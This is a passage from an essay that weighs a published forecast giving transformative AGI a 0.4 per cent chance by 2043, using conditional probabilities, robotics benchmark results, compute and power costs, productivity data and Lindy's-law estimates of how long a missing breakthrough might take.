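| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
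| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the algorithms requirement a 60 per cent chance, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that in 2043 nobody will have a method that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. They think 20 years is a short time to solve such a problem, and they point out that AI scientists have often been too confident about the pace of progress.

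An AI with the right algorithms would still have to learn each job. A program can become superhuman at Go in days because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. Driving is harder because simulated roads are imperfect and real mistakes are expensive. Feedback is even slower for someone who runs a company or teaches children to swim. If researchers found the algorithms only in 2038, an AI would have five years to learn nearly every occupation. Thousands of copies could run at once and pool what they learn. This works well when they can practise in a good simulation, but less well when a learner has to see the consequences of one action before choosing the next, which is why the essay gives fast learning only a 40 per cent chance.

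The next two conditions after running cost concern manufacturing. Automating physical jobs requires robots, and replacing a large share of the world's workers requires enough chips and electricity to run their replacements.

Each of the last five conditions is that no event of a particular kind, such as a war or a depression, delays transformative AGI beyond 2043. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a 10 per cent chance of a severe one over the period and assume that about half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay, which gives a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition. The figure for war largely reflects the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Together, the five possible delays reduce the probability left after the first five conditions by 62 per cent.

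### Where the 16 per cent comes from

The running-cost requirement has the lowest probability on the list. The estimate starts from the human brain, the only known system that can do every human job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that it would take about a million arithmetic operations to reproduce what one synapse, a connection between nerve cells, does each time it fires. For a whole brain, that is roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

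By a rough calculation, the hardware of 2023 fell far short of this. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip that year, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching the lower figure would take 100,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, one AI worker would cost $250,000 an hour, which is 10,000 times the ceiling of $25. In the essay's scenario, a future chip is a hundred times as cost-effective as the H100, which would bring the price down to $2,500 an hour. To reach $25, software would then have to do a brain's work with a hundredth of the operations, or a thousandth at the higher figure for the brain.

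Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give AI about a 20 per cent chance of being a thousand times as efficient as their estimate for biology, and they do not claim that it must imitate neurons. The 16 per cent is an average over many possible computing needs, so it does not depend on a single figure for the brain.

### What success with language models would change

LLMs bear most directly on the conditions about algorithms and fast learning, which have forecast probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. If LLMs had already met both conditions in full, the final figure would rise from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. If running costs were also certain to fall below $25 an hour, it would be 10.4 per cent. Dropping robots from the definition as well would raise it to 17.3 per cent. Chips, power and the five possible delays would account for the rest of the shortfall.

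These figures partly support the second premise. Even complete success at learning leaves the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at about one in 60. The increase is small in percentage points, but it is fourfold, which might matter a great deal to a government that prepares for unlikely disasters. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also put the chance by 2100 at 41 per cent, so their median falls after 2100, and a calculation that covers only 2043 does not show how far that median would move.

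### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that forecasters should not reason this way at all. In what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy", a forecaster lists many stages that must all succeed, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a very small number. He thinks three errors usually produce the low result. Forecasters do not raise their estimates for later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so every added stage lowers the answer, which gives a sceptic a reason to keep adding stages.

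His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six hurdles and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 per cent. After Trump cleared four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of clearing the last two. Prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74 per cent, which required roughly 90 per cent for one hurdle and 80 for the other. Trump's early victories had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

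A made-up example shows how large this error can be. Imagine ten hurdles that are either all easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each, or all hard, with a 30 per cent chance. A forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely, so gives each hurdle a 60 per cent chance. Multiplying these ten chances together gives 0.6 per cent. But success at the first hurdle is evidence that the hurdles are easy, so the chance at the second should rise to 75 per cent. After two successes it should be 84 per cent, and with further successes it approaches 90. The correct chance of clearing all ten is 17 per cent, almost 30 times as high as 0.6 per cent.

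Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know the rule and say they followed it. They gave chips and power 46 per cent on the assumption that the world already has the algorithms, fast learning, low running costs and good robots, and would have given a much lower figure otherwise. Yudkowsky replies to this kind of defence that people who know the rule still adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their beliefs less than seeing one does.

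Yudkowsky used the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an extreme example of the fallacy. Kaufman objected that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far likelier than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he asks whether multiplying the probabilities of stages usually misleads people, and notes that businesses routinely do this to estimate how many visitors will buy something. A reader of Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters there multiplied stages "all the time".

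Kaufman is right about the mathematics. The chance that several things all happen always equals the product of their conditional probabilities, so the method cannot be a fallacy in itself. Yudkowsky's point is about how people estimate those probabilities, and the only way to apply it to the essay is to look for particular estimates that seem wrong.

### Success that arrives early

The forecast gives a 70 per cent chance that war will not delay AGI. An invasion of Taiwan could stop AI progress in a world that depends on Taiwanese chip factories, but the estimate already assumes a massive expansion of chip production, which would probably put many factories in other countries. When a critic raised this, the authors agreed that their figure might be too pessimistic. Raising it to 90 per cent moves the result only from 0.4 to 0.5 per cent. Deleting all five possible delays brings it only to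 1.1 per cent, because the result is low mainly due to the first five conditions.

How much a delay changes the forecast depends on when transformative AGI would otherwise arrive. The probability for 2043 depends on whether a condition is met by then, but not on how early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive near the end of the period, when a two-year setback would be enough to miss the deadline. They accept that delays would matter much less if it were on track to arrive early.

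If LLMs had met the two learning conditions in 2026, robot makers and chip manufacturers would have 17 years to work with the finished software. Their chances of success should then be higher than if the algorithms appeared in 2040. Suppose the extra time raised the figures for robots and for chips and power to 80 per cent each, and raised the combined chance of avoiding a long delay from 38 to 60 per cent. The 1.7 per cent would become about 6 per cent, and the 10.4 per cent would become 38. These inputs are only illustrative, but running cost matters most among the conditions. As long as the chance of meeting it stays at 16 per cent, the forecast remains low even with generous figures for everything else.

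### Other routes and trade-offs

The latest-date rule assumes that every requirement is necessary. If a part can arrive by more than one route, its date is the earliest among those routes. In the example with three parts and 30 years, suppose each part has two independent routes, each equally likely to succeed at any time in the period. The median wait falls from 23.8 years to 16.4, even though the forecaster is no more optimistic about any single route.

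The essay lists five kinds of event that could delay transformative AGI but none that could speed it up. An arms race between governments might push spending far beyond normal commercial levels. An AI that was brilliant but expensive to run might work out how to make cheap ones, and an economic boom might pay for the factories. If each of these three had a 5 per cent chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise not have it by then, the overall chance would be about 14 per cent instead of 0.4. Even at 1 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. The authors accepted that they had given such scenarios no explicit probability and that including them produces much higher numbers.

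There is a reasonable case for leaving out events that would speed up development. If the first five conditions together have only a 1 per cent chance of being met, most scenarios miss the deadline by a wide margin, and saving a few years would not change that. Losing a few years, however, can easily make a scenario that was barely on schedule miss the deadline. Still, when the starting figure is 0.4 per cent, even a remote chance of an event that speeds up development enough to meet the deadline can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

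Extra progress on one requirement can also make up for a shortfall on another, and then multiplying their chances gives the wrong answer. Suppose cheap AI needs a 10,000-fold fall in cost, and chips and software each have an even chance of supplying at least a factor of 100. A forecaster who requires that much from both multiplies the chances and gets 25 per cent. But a factor of 1,000 from software and only 10 from chips would also cut the cost 10,000-fold. If each is as likely to exceed 100 by a given factor as to fall short by it, the chance of reaching 10,000 is 50 per cent.

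Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid this mistake within their condition on running cost, which adds together the gains from chips and software. The mistake is harder to avoid between conditions, because more efficient software needs fewer chips and less power, and a more skilful AI might manage with clumsier robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders disagree with the point about robots, and they have good evidence. Many people would operate a robot remotely for low wages, which would combine human intelligence with an existing machine, yet companies seldom employ anyone this way. This suggests that existing robots are still inadequate for most physical jobs, however intelligent the operator.

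### Running costs, chips and power

The success of LLMs gives some reason to doubt the essay's estimate of running costs. In 2023 GPT-4 could already write text for far less than the essay's limit of $25 an hour for a human equivalent. The same is true of any model priced at $25 per million tokens, because $25 then buys roughly 750,000 words, more than a person could write in months.

Driving gives a similar result. If driving used a tenth of a human brain, the essay's estimate would imply that it takes at least 10¹⁹ operations a second. The computers in self-driving cars perform about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025. Either driving needs much less than a tenth of a brain, or software can do some of the brain's work with thousands of times fewer operations than the essay's central estimate. The essay had also cited the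 slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence that algorithms were missing and that learning from the real world takes a long time. Too little computing power would also have explained that slow progress, so the same evidence lowered the essay's estimates for several conditions.

AGI may still be expensive to run. The contest's definition covers nearly all valuable tasks, so the price has to be low enough even for the tasks that need the most computation. Nobody knows what it would cost to run an AI that could do jobs no AI can do yet. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that models still struggle with complex work in the real world. It describes experiments that put AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between well-defined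 tasks and messy ones among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The low price of generating text is weak evidence of what a competent AI café manager would cost, because the manager might need far more computation or expensive human supervision.

According to the paper, each tenfold reduction in its estimate of the computation the brain needs would add about ten percentage points to the 16 per cent. A hundredfold reduction would therefore raise that figure to about 36 per cent, and the final result to 0.9 per cent. Someone who thinks the evidence from text and driving justifies a much larger correction could reasonably treat low running costs as likely. In that case, 10.4 per cent would be a better starting point than 1.7 per cent.

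The number of chips and the amount of power needed both depend on how much computation an AI worker requires, which is unknown. An H100 draws about 700 watts. If one chip could do one person's work, a billion AI workers would draw 700 gigawatts before cooling, about a fifth of the world's average electricity generation of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. If each worker needed ten chips at $2.50 an hour apiece, it would cost $25 an hour, which is exactly the essay's ceiling. But a billion such workers would draw 7,000 gigawatts, about twice what the world generates. An AI worker can therefore be affordable to its first employers long before there is enough hardware for everyone.

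Faster invention may not remove this obstacle quickly. Sanders doubts that even superhuman AGI would move the world away from semiconductor transistors in less than 15 years. If that is right, a superhuman system built in 2030 would still depend in 2043 on the kind of chips factories already make, though designers could keep improving them. Better software could relieve the shortage sooner, because it can reduce the number of chips each worker needs and doesn't require new factories.

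The weight these industrial conditions deserve depends on the question. LEAP's definition doesn't require robots, and for a professional who costs $100 an hour, its price limit is 20 times the essay's. By the essay's rule of thumb, the higher limit would raise the 16 per cent to about 29 per cent. LEAP also requires only that the system be on sale, not that a billion copies exist. With these changes, the essay's figures give 2.6 per cent by 2043, or about 11 per cent if the two learning conditions are treated as certain to be met. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave roughly 20 per cent by 2039. The difference in definitions therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement, most of which comes from the estimates for learning, running cost and delays.

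The contrast is greater still for AGI that only has to exist, at any price. Sanders considers AGI by 2043 "much, much" more likely than transformative AGI by then. The essay gives no separate figure for it, but its 60 per cent probability of getting the algorithms is a rough upper limit, since an expensive machine with the right algorithms could be general without replacing the world's workforce. A success with LLMs that settled the question of algorithms would raise a forecast of this kind of AGI by a very large amount, even though it would raise the essay's own forecast by less than one percentage point.

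## What language-model progress shows about technology in general

The third premise is that LLM progress is weak evidence about how soon the other required technologies will arrive. The forecast depends heavily on this premise because, in the three-part example, evidence that the missing parts would arrive sooner shortened the expected wait far more than finishing one part did. A chatbot or a proof doesn't directly show when other technologies will arrive, so a forecaster has to judge how strongly its success suggests that they will come quickly.

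### What one success is worth

Suppose two technologies are missing and a forecaster considers two hypotheses. In a fast world, each technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 15 years. In a slow world, each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 30. If the forecaster gives the two worlds even odds, the chance that both technologies exist after *t* years, for any *t* up to 15, is

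½ × (*t*/15)² + ½ × (*t*/30)²

This reaches one half at 13.4 years, which is the median wait.

Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds of the fast world by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is in the fast world than in the slow one. If LLMs as good as today's had an 80 per cent chance of existing by now in the fast world and a 20 per cent chance in the slow world, the ratio is 4. The fast world's probability rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and the median wait falls by almost two years, to 11.5 years. If LLMs had a two-in-three chance even in the slow world, the ratio is only 1.2. The fast world's probability then rises to 55 per cent, and the median wait falls by about four months, to 13.1 years.

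People who began as sceptics should often change their forecasts more. Someone who gave the fast world only a 10 per cent chance would start with a median of 20 years, and the same ratio of 4 would cut that median to 15.8 years.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only when each observation adds separate evidence. Three successes with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64, enough to make the fast world almost certain. But GPT-4, coding agents and the Riemann proof all came from one line of research, and after the first success the later ones were more likely in either world. Multiplying their ratios would therefore count much of the same evidence three times.

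### Causes that technologies share

Technologies can speed up together without helping one another, because the same things drive them. Computing power is the clearest example. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. The chips in the new data centres can train a robot controller as well as a chatbot. Companies and their researchers also move between fields. OpenAI once closed its robotics team because robot data cost too much, but it now plans to build humanoid robots, according to *Is OpenAI Itself the OpenAI of Robotics?* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin. Methods spread too. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and others soon applied it to images, proteins and robots.

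LLMs showed how much AI abilities can improve when a fairly simple training procedure uses more computing power. A forecaster who already knew about falling chip prices and growing AI budgets learns nothing more about those trends from a better chatbot.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applies this reasoning to AI methods that do not exist yet. Greenblatt thinks LLM progress matters partly because something close to an LLM may become AGI, and partly because it is evidence of how fast later paradigms will progress. Greenblatt expects computing power to be a key driver of those too, and expects people to build a bad version of a new technology before a good one. A commenter considered this weaker evidence than Greenblatt did, because LLMs do best at tasks that need little long-term context, and a later paradigm would have to handle the rest. Their disagreement is about how fast a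 method improves once it exists. LLM progress could be an excellent guide to that but of little use in predicting when someone will invent the method.

Investment is a shared cause of progress only for the technologies that receive it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calculates that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22 per cent in a year. In *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy*, Brainard (2025) argues that AI's demand for capital raises the cost of finance and crowds out investment elsewhere. The spending that speeds up the development of robot controllers could therefore slow the development of a technology that requires a different kind of factory.

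### Robots as a test

Robotics is the best available test of the third premise. Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI requires robots, and moving a hand seems to have little in common with predicting text. If the two fields advance independently, people should have learned almost nothing about robots from the rapid progress of LLMs.

Most of the leading robot controllers are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model, which is an LLM that also accepts images and has been trained on pictures and text from the web. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, which include camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the movements that carried it out. The finished model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces a short series of movements. After the robot makes them, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.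 Web training helps the model recognise a cup it has never seen, and the robot recordings teach it how to grip one.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) explains that developers train models on recordings from many robots, places and tasks in the hope that the models will handle new ones with few or no examples. When the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented its model in *π0.5* (2025), it noted that robots could already perform acrobatics and fold laundry. It considered the biggest challenge to be doing even a simple task correctly in a new home.

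*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) indicates roughly what each stage of training contributes. On a real robot arm, a web-trained vision-language model without extra robot pretraining succeeded at 77.5 per cent of short, familiar tasks, but only 47.5 per cent of longer tasks with unfamiliar objects. VLAct, which had the extra pretraining, scored 92.5 and 82.5 per cent. Web training was a useful start, but the robot pretraining helped most on the longer tasks with unfamiliar objects. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) scales robot training up to over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Its model beat the previous best result on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, by 10.8 percentage points.

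The company Figure tested its humanoid robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 rented homes that the robots had never entered. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56 per cent of the trials with a model called Helix 2.5. According to Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. However, Figure had trained the model on the same three jobs elsewhere, so the test covered new homes and objects but not new kinds of work. Figure also ran the test itself.

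General-purpose LLMs have become good at controlling robots. In August 2025, Anthropic asked staff who were not roboticists to program a robot dog, and found that its model Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026, a newer model, Opus 4.7, did everything the human teams had managed, without help and about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) still say in *Project Fetch* that LLMs are far from solving robotics.

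OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with an emphasis on computer use and 3D modelling. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Jiqizhixin reported simple trials in which Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

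*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares Astra with specialised systems on 12 benchmarks. Astra's weights stayed fixed, but before each test it could study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train robot models, and write notes and code for its own use. It matched or beat the best published results on most of the benchmarks. On RoboDojo, which requires precise work with two arms, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent, when it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It often detected a failed movement and tried something else.

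On eight real robots, Astra was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Safety rules and mechanical limits prevent a real robot from retrying endlessly, and demonstrations are expensive to collect. Studying demonstrations also helped little on tasks that differed from those demonstrated, so this success leaves the problem of lasting, general learning unsolved.

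The newest LLMs do better still. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which LLMs control a simulated humanoid. A model practises each task five times, keeping its notes and code, then attempts the task in ten scenes with new rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, but no model put any laundry in the washing machine. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), LLMs now hold the top two places in Playground's index of robot controllers, ahead of every model designed for robots.

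| Source | System and task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | VLAct: longer tasks with unfamiliar objects | Real arm | 82.5%, counting completed steps |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Xiaomi-Robotics-1: kitchen tasks | Simulation, with some new combinations of tasks | 57.4% |
| Salvador | Helix 2.5: tidying, towels and beds | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6.2 Astra: ten household and industrial tasks | Simulation, new scenes | 61% |
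| Playground | Best LLM: the hardest tasks on one benchmark | Real robots | About 10% |

The last row best shows how much remains to be done. Each success on those hardest tasks took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens, or $230 an hour. That is nine times the maximum hourly cost in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay, and it excludes the cost of the robot. In late November, Sina Tech's *Both Score Zero in Physical Manipulation* (2026) reported on a new exam based on real jobs, such as making coffee and milk tea. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero at handling objects.

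Playground calculates that, if the pace since September continued for a year, the best LLM would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend covers only three months, and most of the gain came from two models released within eight days of each other, so it can't support a forecast for a year.

These results still count heavily against the idea that language and robotics advance independently. Playground reports a correlation of 0.81 between 21 LLMs' rankings in coding and in robot control, as one would expect, since LLMs control robots by writing code. The newest leaders in robot control do much better than their coding scores predict, and Playground suggests that their developers trained them specifically for robots. If so, robot skill did not follow automatically from better language models, but their developers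 needed little time to add it.

When an LLM itself controls a robot, however, its success mainly shows that LLMs can supply part of a required technology. Helix 2.5 is a cleaner test of the third premise because it does not contain an LLM. Tencent Technology reports that Figure started it from random weights and trained it on recordings of people, whereas the previous version had started from a vision-language model. An otherwise identical model without this training completed only 9 per cent of the trials. The method behind LLMs, pretraining a large network on a huge and varied record of human behaviour, therefore also worked in robotics with entirely different data, and people who expected that in 2023 because of LLMs' success were right.

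### The advantage of internet text

The strongest reason for a low likelihood ratio is that language models had an unusual source of training data. People had spent decades putting text online for their own purposes, and developers could collect it at little cost. The text recorded knowledge of almost every subject in the form the models had to produce. LLMs might therefore have succeeded early even if progress everywhere else was slow.

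No similar record exists of how to move. Figure says in *Introducing Index* that generalisation is a data problem, and that the data it tried to buy was too limited in quantity, variety and quality. It then launched an app to collect recordings from the public. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that the company plans to pay people a billion dollars in a year to film their chores. The collection, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate it would match the 100,000 hours used to train Xiaomi's model in two days, although a robot learns less from a video of a person's hands than from a recording of a robot's own movements.

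Physical Intelligence has evidence that this difference matters less as training becomes more varied. A robot model with little previous training represents human and robot movements quite separately. Physical Intelligence found that with more varied robot data, the two representations overlap more, and the model gets better at tasks that only people have demonstrated.

Another robotics company, Generalist AI, found that robot models improve predictably with more data and computing power, as LLMs do. But its smaller models stopped learning from new data, a problem researchers had seen in language models only at much smaller sizes. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* suggests that common sense about the physical world may need more computing power to begin developing than language does. It connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the tasks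 people do without effort, such as seeing and grasping, are the hardest for machines.

Xinzhiyuan's *Upset at RoboColiseum* reports a test that illustrates the everyday knowledge text leaves out. An LLM recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

Companies can evidently buy part of the equivalent for robotics of the data that the web provided free for language models. The lack of free data has made progress in robotics more expensive but hasn't prevented it, so it is a weaker objection to generalizing from language models to robotics than it seemed a few years ago. It remains a strong objection for skills that hardly anyone can record, such as the judgement behind a decision whose results take ten years to appear.

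### First steps and self-driving cars

People have read too much into an early success before. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammatical rules. One of the project's leaders thought practical translation might be three to five years away. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation full time, came to think that extrapolating from early results in this way was a fallacy. He argued that getting from nothing to a poor translation is usually much easier than getting from a poor translation to a good one.

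Bar-Hillel's best-known example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." To see that "pen" means a child's playpen, a translator has to know how big boxes and writing pens are, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect a machine to have such general knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, later extended the criticism to AI as a whole, calling the mistake the first-step fallacy. He credited his brother Stuart with comparing it to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

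Bar-Hillel was right that good machine translation was far off, since it took about 60 more years. But he was wrong to treat general knowledge as out of reach for machines, and today's LLMs handle his playpen example easily. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a technology will advance quickly after its first step, and it applies to each technology separately. LLMs are well past the first step in mathematics, but a robot that makes half the beds in unfamiliar homes may not be.

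Self-driving cars show how long the later steps can take. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for crossing about 150 miles of desert without a driver, and the best vehicle covered about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised ordinary people self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla still had none when Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020.

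Optimists about self-driving cars were wrong by years, even though they had good reasons for confidence. They had plenty of money and faster chips, and from 2012 neural networks transformed computer vision, which a car needs. But a demonstration only has to handle common situations, while a taxi also has to handle rare ones, and one bad mistake can kill someone. A household robot faces a milder version of the same problem. This is good evidence that a technology can benefit from the same causes of progress as language models, and produce impressive demonstrations, while a dependable product is still years away.

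Waymo grew quickly once its service worked. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026, across six American metropolitan areas. That is still a very small number in a country with over 230 million licensed drivers, but a forecaster who concluded in 2019 that driverless taxis were a fantasy would also have made a serious mistake. Waymo's public service began two years before ChatGPT, so its success is also evidence of wider progress in AI that LLMs did not cause.

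### Whether inventions come in separate jumps

In comments on *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis gives a different reason to expect little from LLM progress, arguing that important inventions do not grow out of the best existing product. Nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Evolution can turn one animal into a very different one through small changes to DNA, as long as every animal in between survives. Ruthenis initially thought technology had no equivalent to this gradual path, so people had to jump from one design to another. If AGI requires such a jump, steady improvement in LLMs does little to help predict when someone will make it.

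Commenters replied that many small gains can add up to a large one. Their example was a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 21 innovations cut the training time by a factor of 15. On average, each innovation made training only about 14 per cent faster. They also pointed out that the transformer, which Ruthenis had offered as an example of a jump, combined several earlier ideas. Attention, its central mechanism, had already been important in machine translation for three years. Work on a pre-transformer design had also shown that language models improve predictably with more data.

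Ruthenis then withdrew the claim that no continuous path exists between technologies, and argued more narrowly that AGI may develop gradually from a line of research that few people now favour, just as cars developed gradually but not from horses. A commenter accepted that technologies are often replaced by rivals that developed separately, but denied that performance usually jumps when this happens. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and early refrigerators could contaminate the ice with ammonia.

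These positions are compatible, and together they limit what forecasters can infer from LLMs. If a rival line of research produces AGI, its early versions will probably be worse than LLMs for some time, and forecasters will learn little about its progress from the best current models. But a rival that uses neural networks would still benefit from the same chips, engineers and training methods as LLMs.

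The likelihood ratio should therefore differ between technologies. The robotics results justify a ratio well above 1.2 for skills that a large network can learn from data that companies can afford, but the history of self-driving cars is a reason to keep it below 4. A ratio of 2 would cut the median wait in the two-technology example from 13.4 years to 12.2. For power stations and chip factories, the ratio should be close to 1, because better language models are almost no evidence of how fast people can build them. The ratio for lasting learning is the hardest to judge. It should be high if developers can add lasting learning to LLMs in many small steps, but low if it requires a different line of research.

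### Productivity statistics

If technology as a whole were speeding up, labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should eventually grow faster. In the US, it grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 per cent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), by the technology policy institute ITIF. *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026) reports an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that growth has averaged 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the average since 2007, but still slower than the average for the six decades before it.

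Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 14 per cent rise in productivity since 2019. In November 2026 he still described the signs of a gain from AI as "debatable and not large". The AI boom has raised US GDP by about 0.6 per cent through construction and a rising stock market, but this comes from higher spending, so it doesn't show that technology is improving faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds only a small effect on productivity and attributes most of the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

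Some other economists are more optimistic, and some are less. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. Ilian Mihov, an economist whom Feng interviewed, attributes none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 to an AI miracle. He calculates that in 2026 the same workers with the same equipment produced less than before.

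An invention doesn't affect productivity until people use it well, so none of this is strong evidence about the speed of invention. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, uses the electrification of factories as an example. Owners had arranged their machinery around one large engine and a system of belts. Electricity made better factories possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building and the work. A new technology can even lower measured productivity at first, because firms spend time and money reorganising before they see any benefit. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, applies it to AI.

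Furman thinks most firms have not made serious use of AI, and that some have hired people to experiment with it but have no results yet. Perhaps a tenth, in Furman's view, have already made large gains. A robot controller that works only in a laboratory does not appear in the figures.

The two-world example shows roughly how little the missing boom should count. If AI had a 25 per cent chance of having already produced an obvious rise in productivity in the fast world, and a 10 per cent chance in the slow one, the absence of such a rise would be 1.2 times as likely in the slow world as in the fast one. A forecaster who started with even odds on the two worlds would lengthen the median wait from 13.4 years to 13.8.

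## How long a missing breakthrough might take

If LLMs fall short of AGI, the forecast depends on how long researchers take to find what is missing. Forecasters cannot track the progress of an invention that does not exist yet, so they rely on indirect methods. Some look at how long ago the last comparable advance came. Others guess how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find one, or assume that each year of research has some unknown chance of success.

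### The time since the last advance

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has already lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. People usually apply it to books or technologies, but it can also apply to a gap between breakthroughs. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is

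P(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula treats today as a random moment in the gap. This gives a 25 per cent chance that at least three quarters of the gap has passed, leaving at most *a*/3 years to wait, and a 50 per cent chance that at least half has passed, leaving at most *a* years. *Statistics for lazy people part 1* uses the same reasoning to estimate how long the human species will survive.

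Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and 16 since modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which he dates to 2010. On that basis, an advance as large as the transformer has a median wait of nine years and a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three. An advance as large as deep learning has a median wait of 16 years and a 25 per cent chance of arriving within about five. Alexander points out that people who think LLMs will suffice for AGI also expect it in roughly three to five years.

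A long wait for a breakthrough can be evidence of a longer wait ahead, even though it does not cause one. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this effect appears even if the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, as long as nobody knows what that chance is. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that breakthroughs come every 5 years on average or every 50. After nine years without a breakthrough, the probability of the faster rate falls from 50 to 17 per cent, because such a wait is much more likely at the slower rate. The forecaster's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough in the next year falls from 10 to 5 per cent, although the actual chance has not changed.

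How long a missing breakthrough might take depends almost entirely on which advance is used as the starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks allows estimates from two to 59 years.

| Advance that starts the clock | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | 25% chance of waiting more than |
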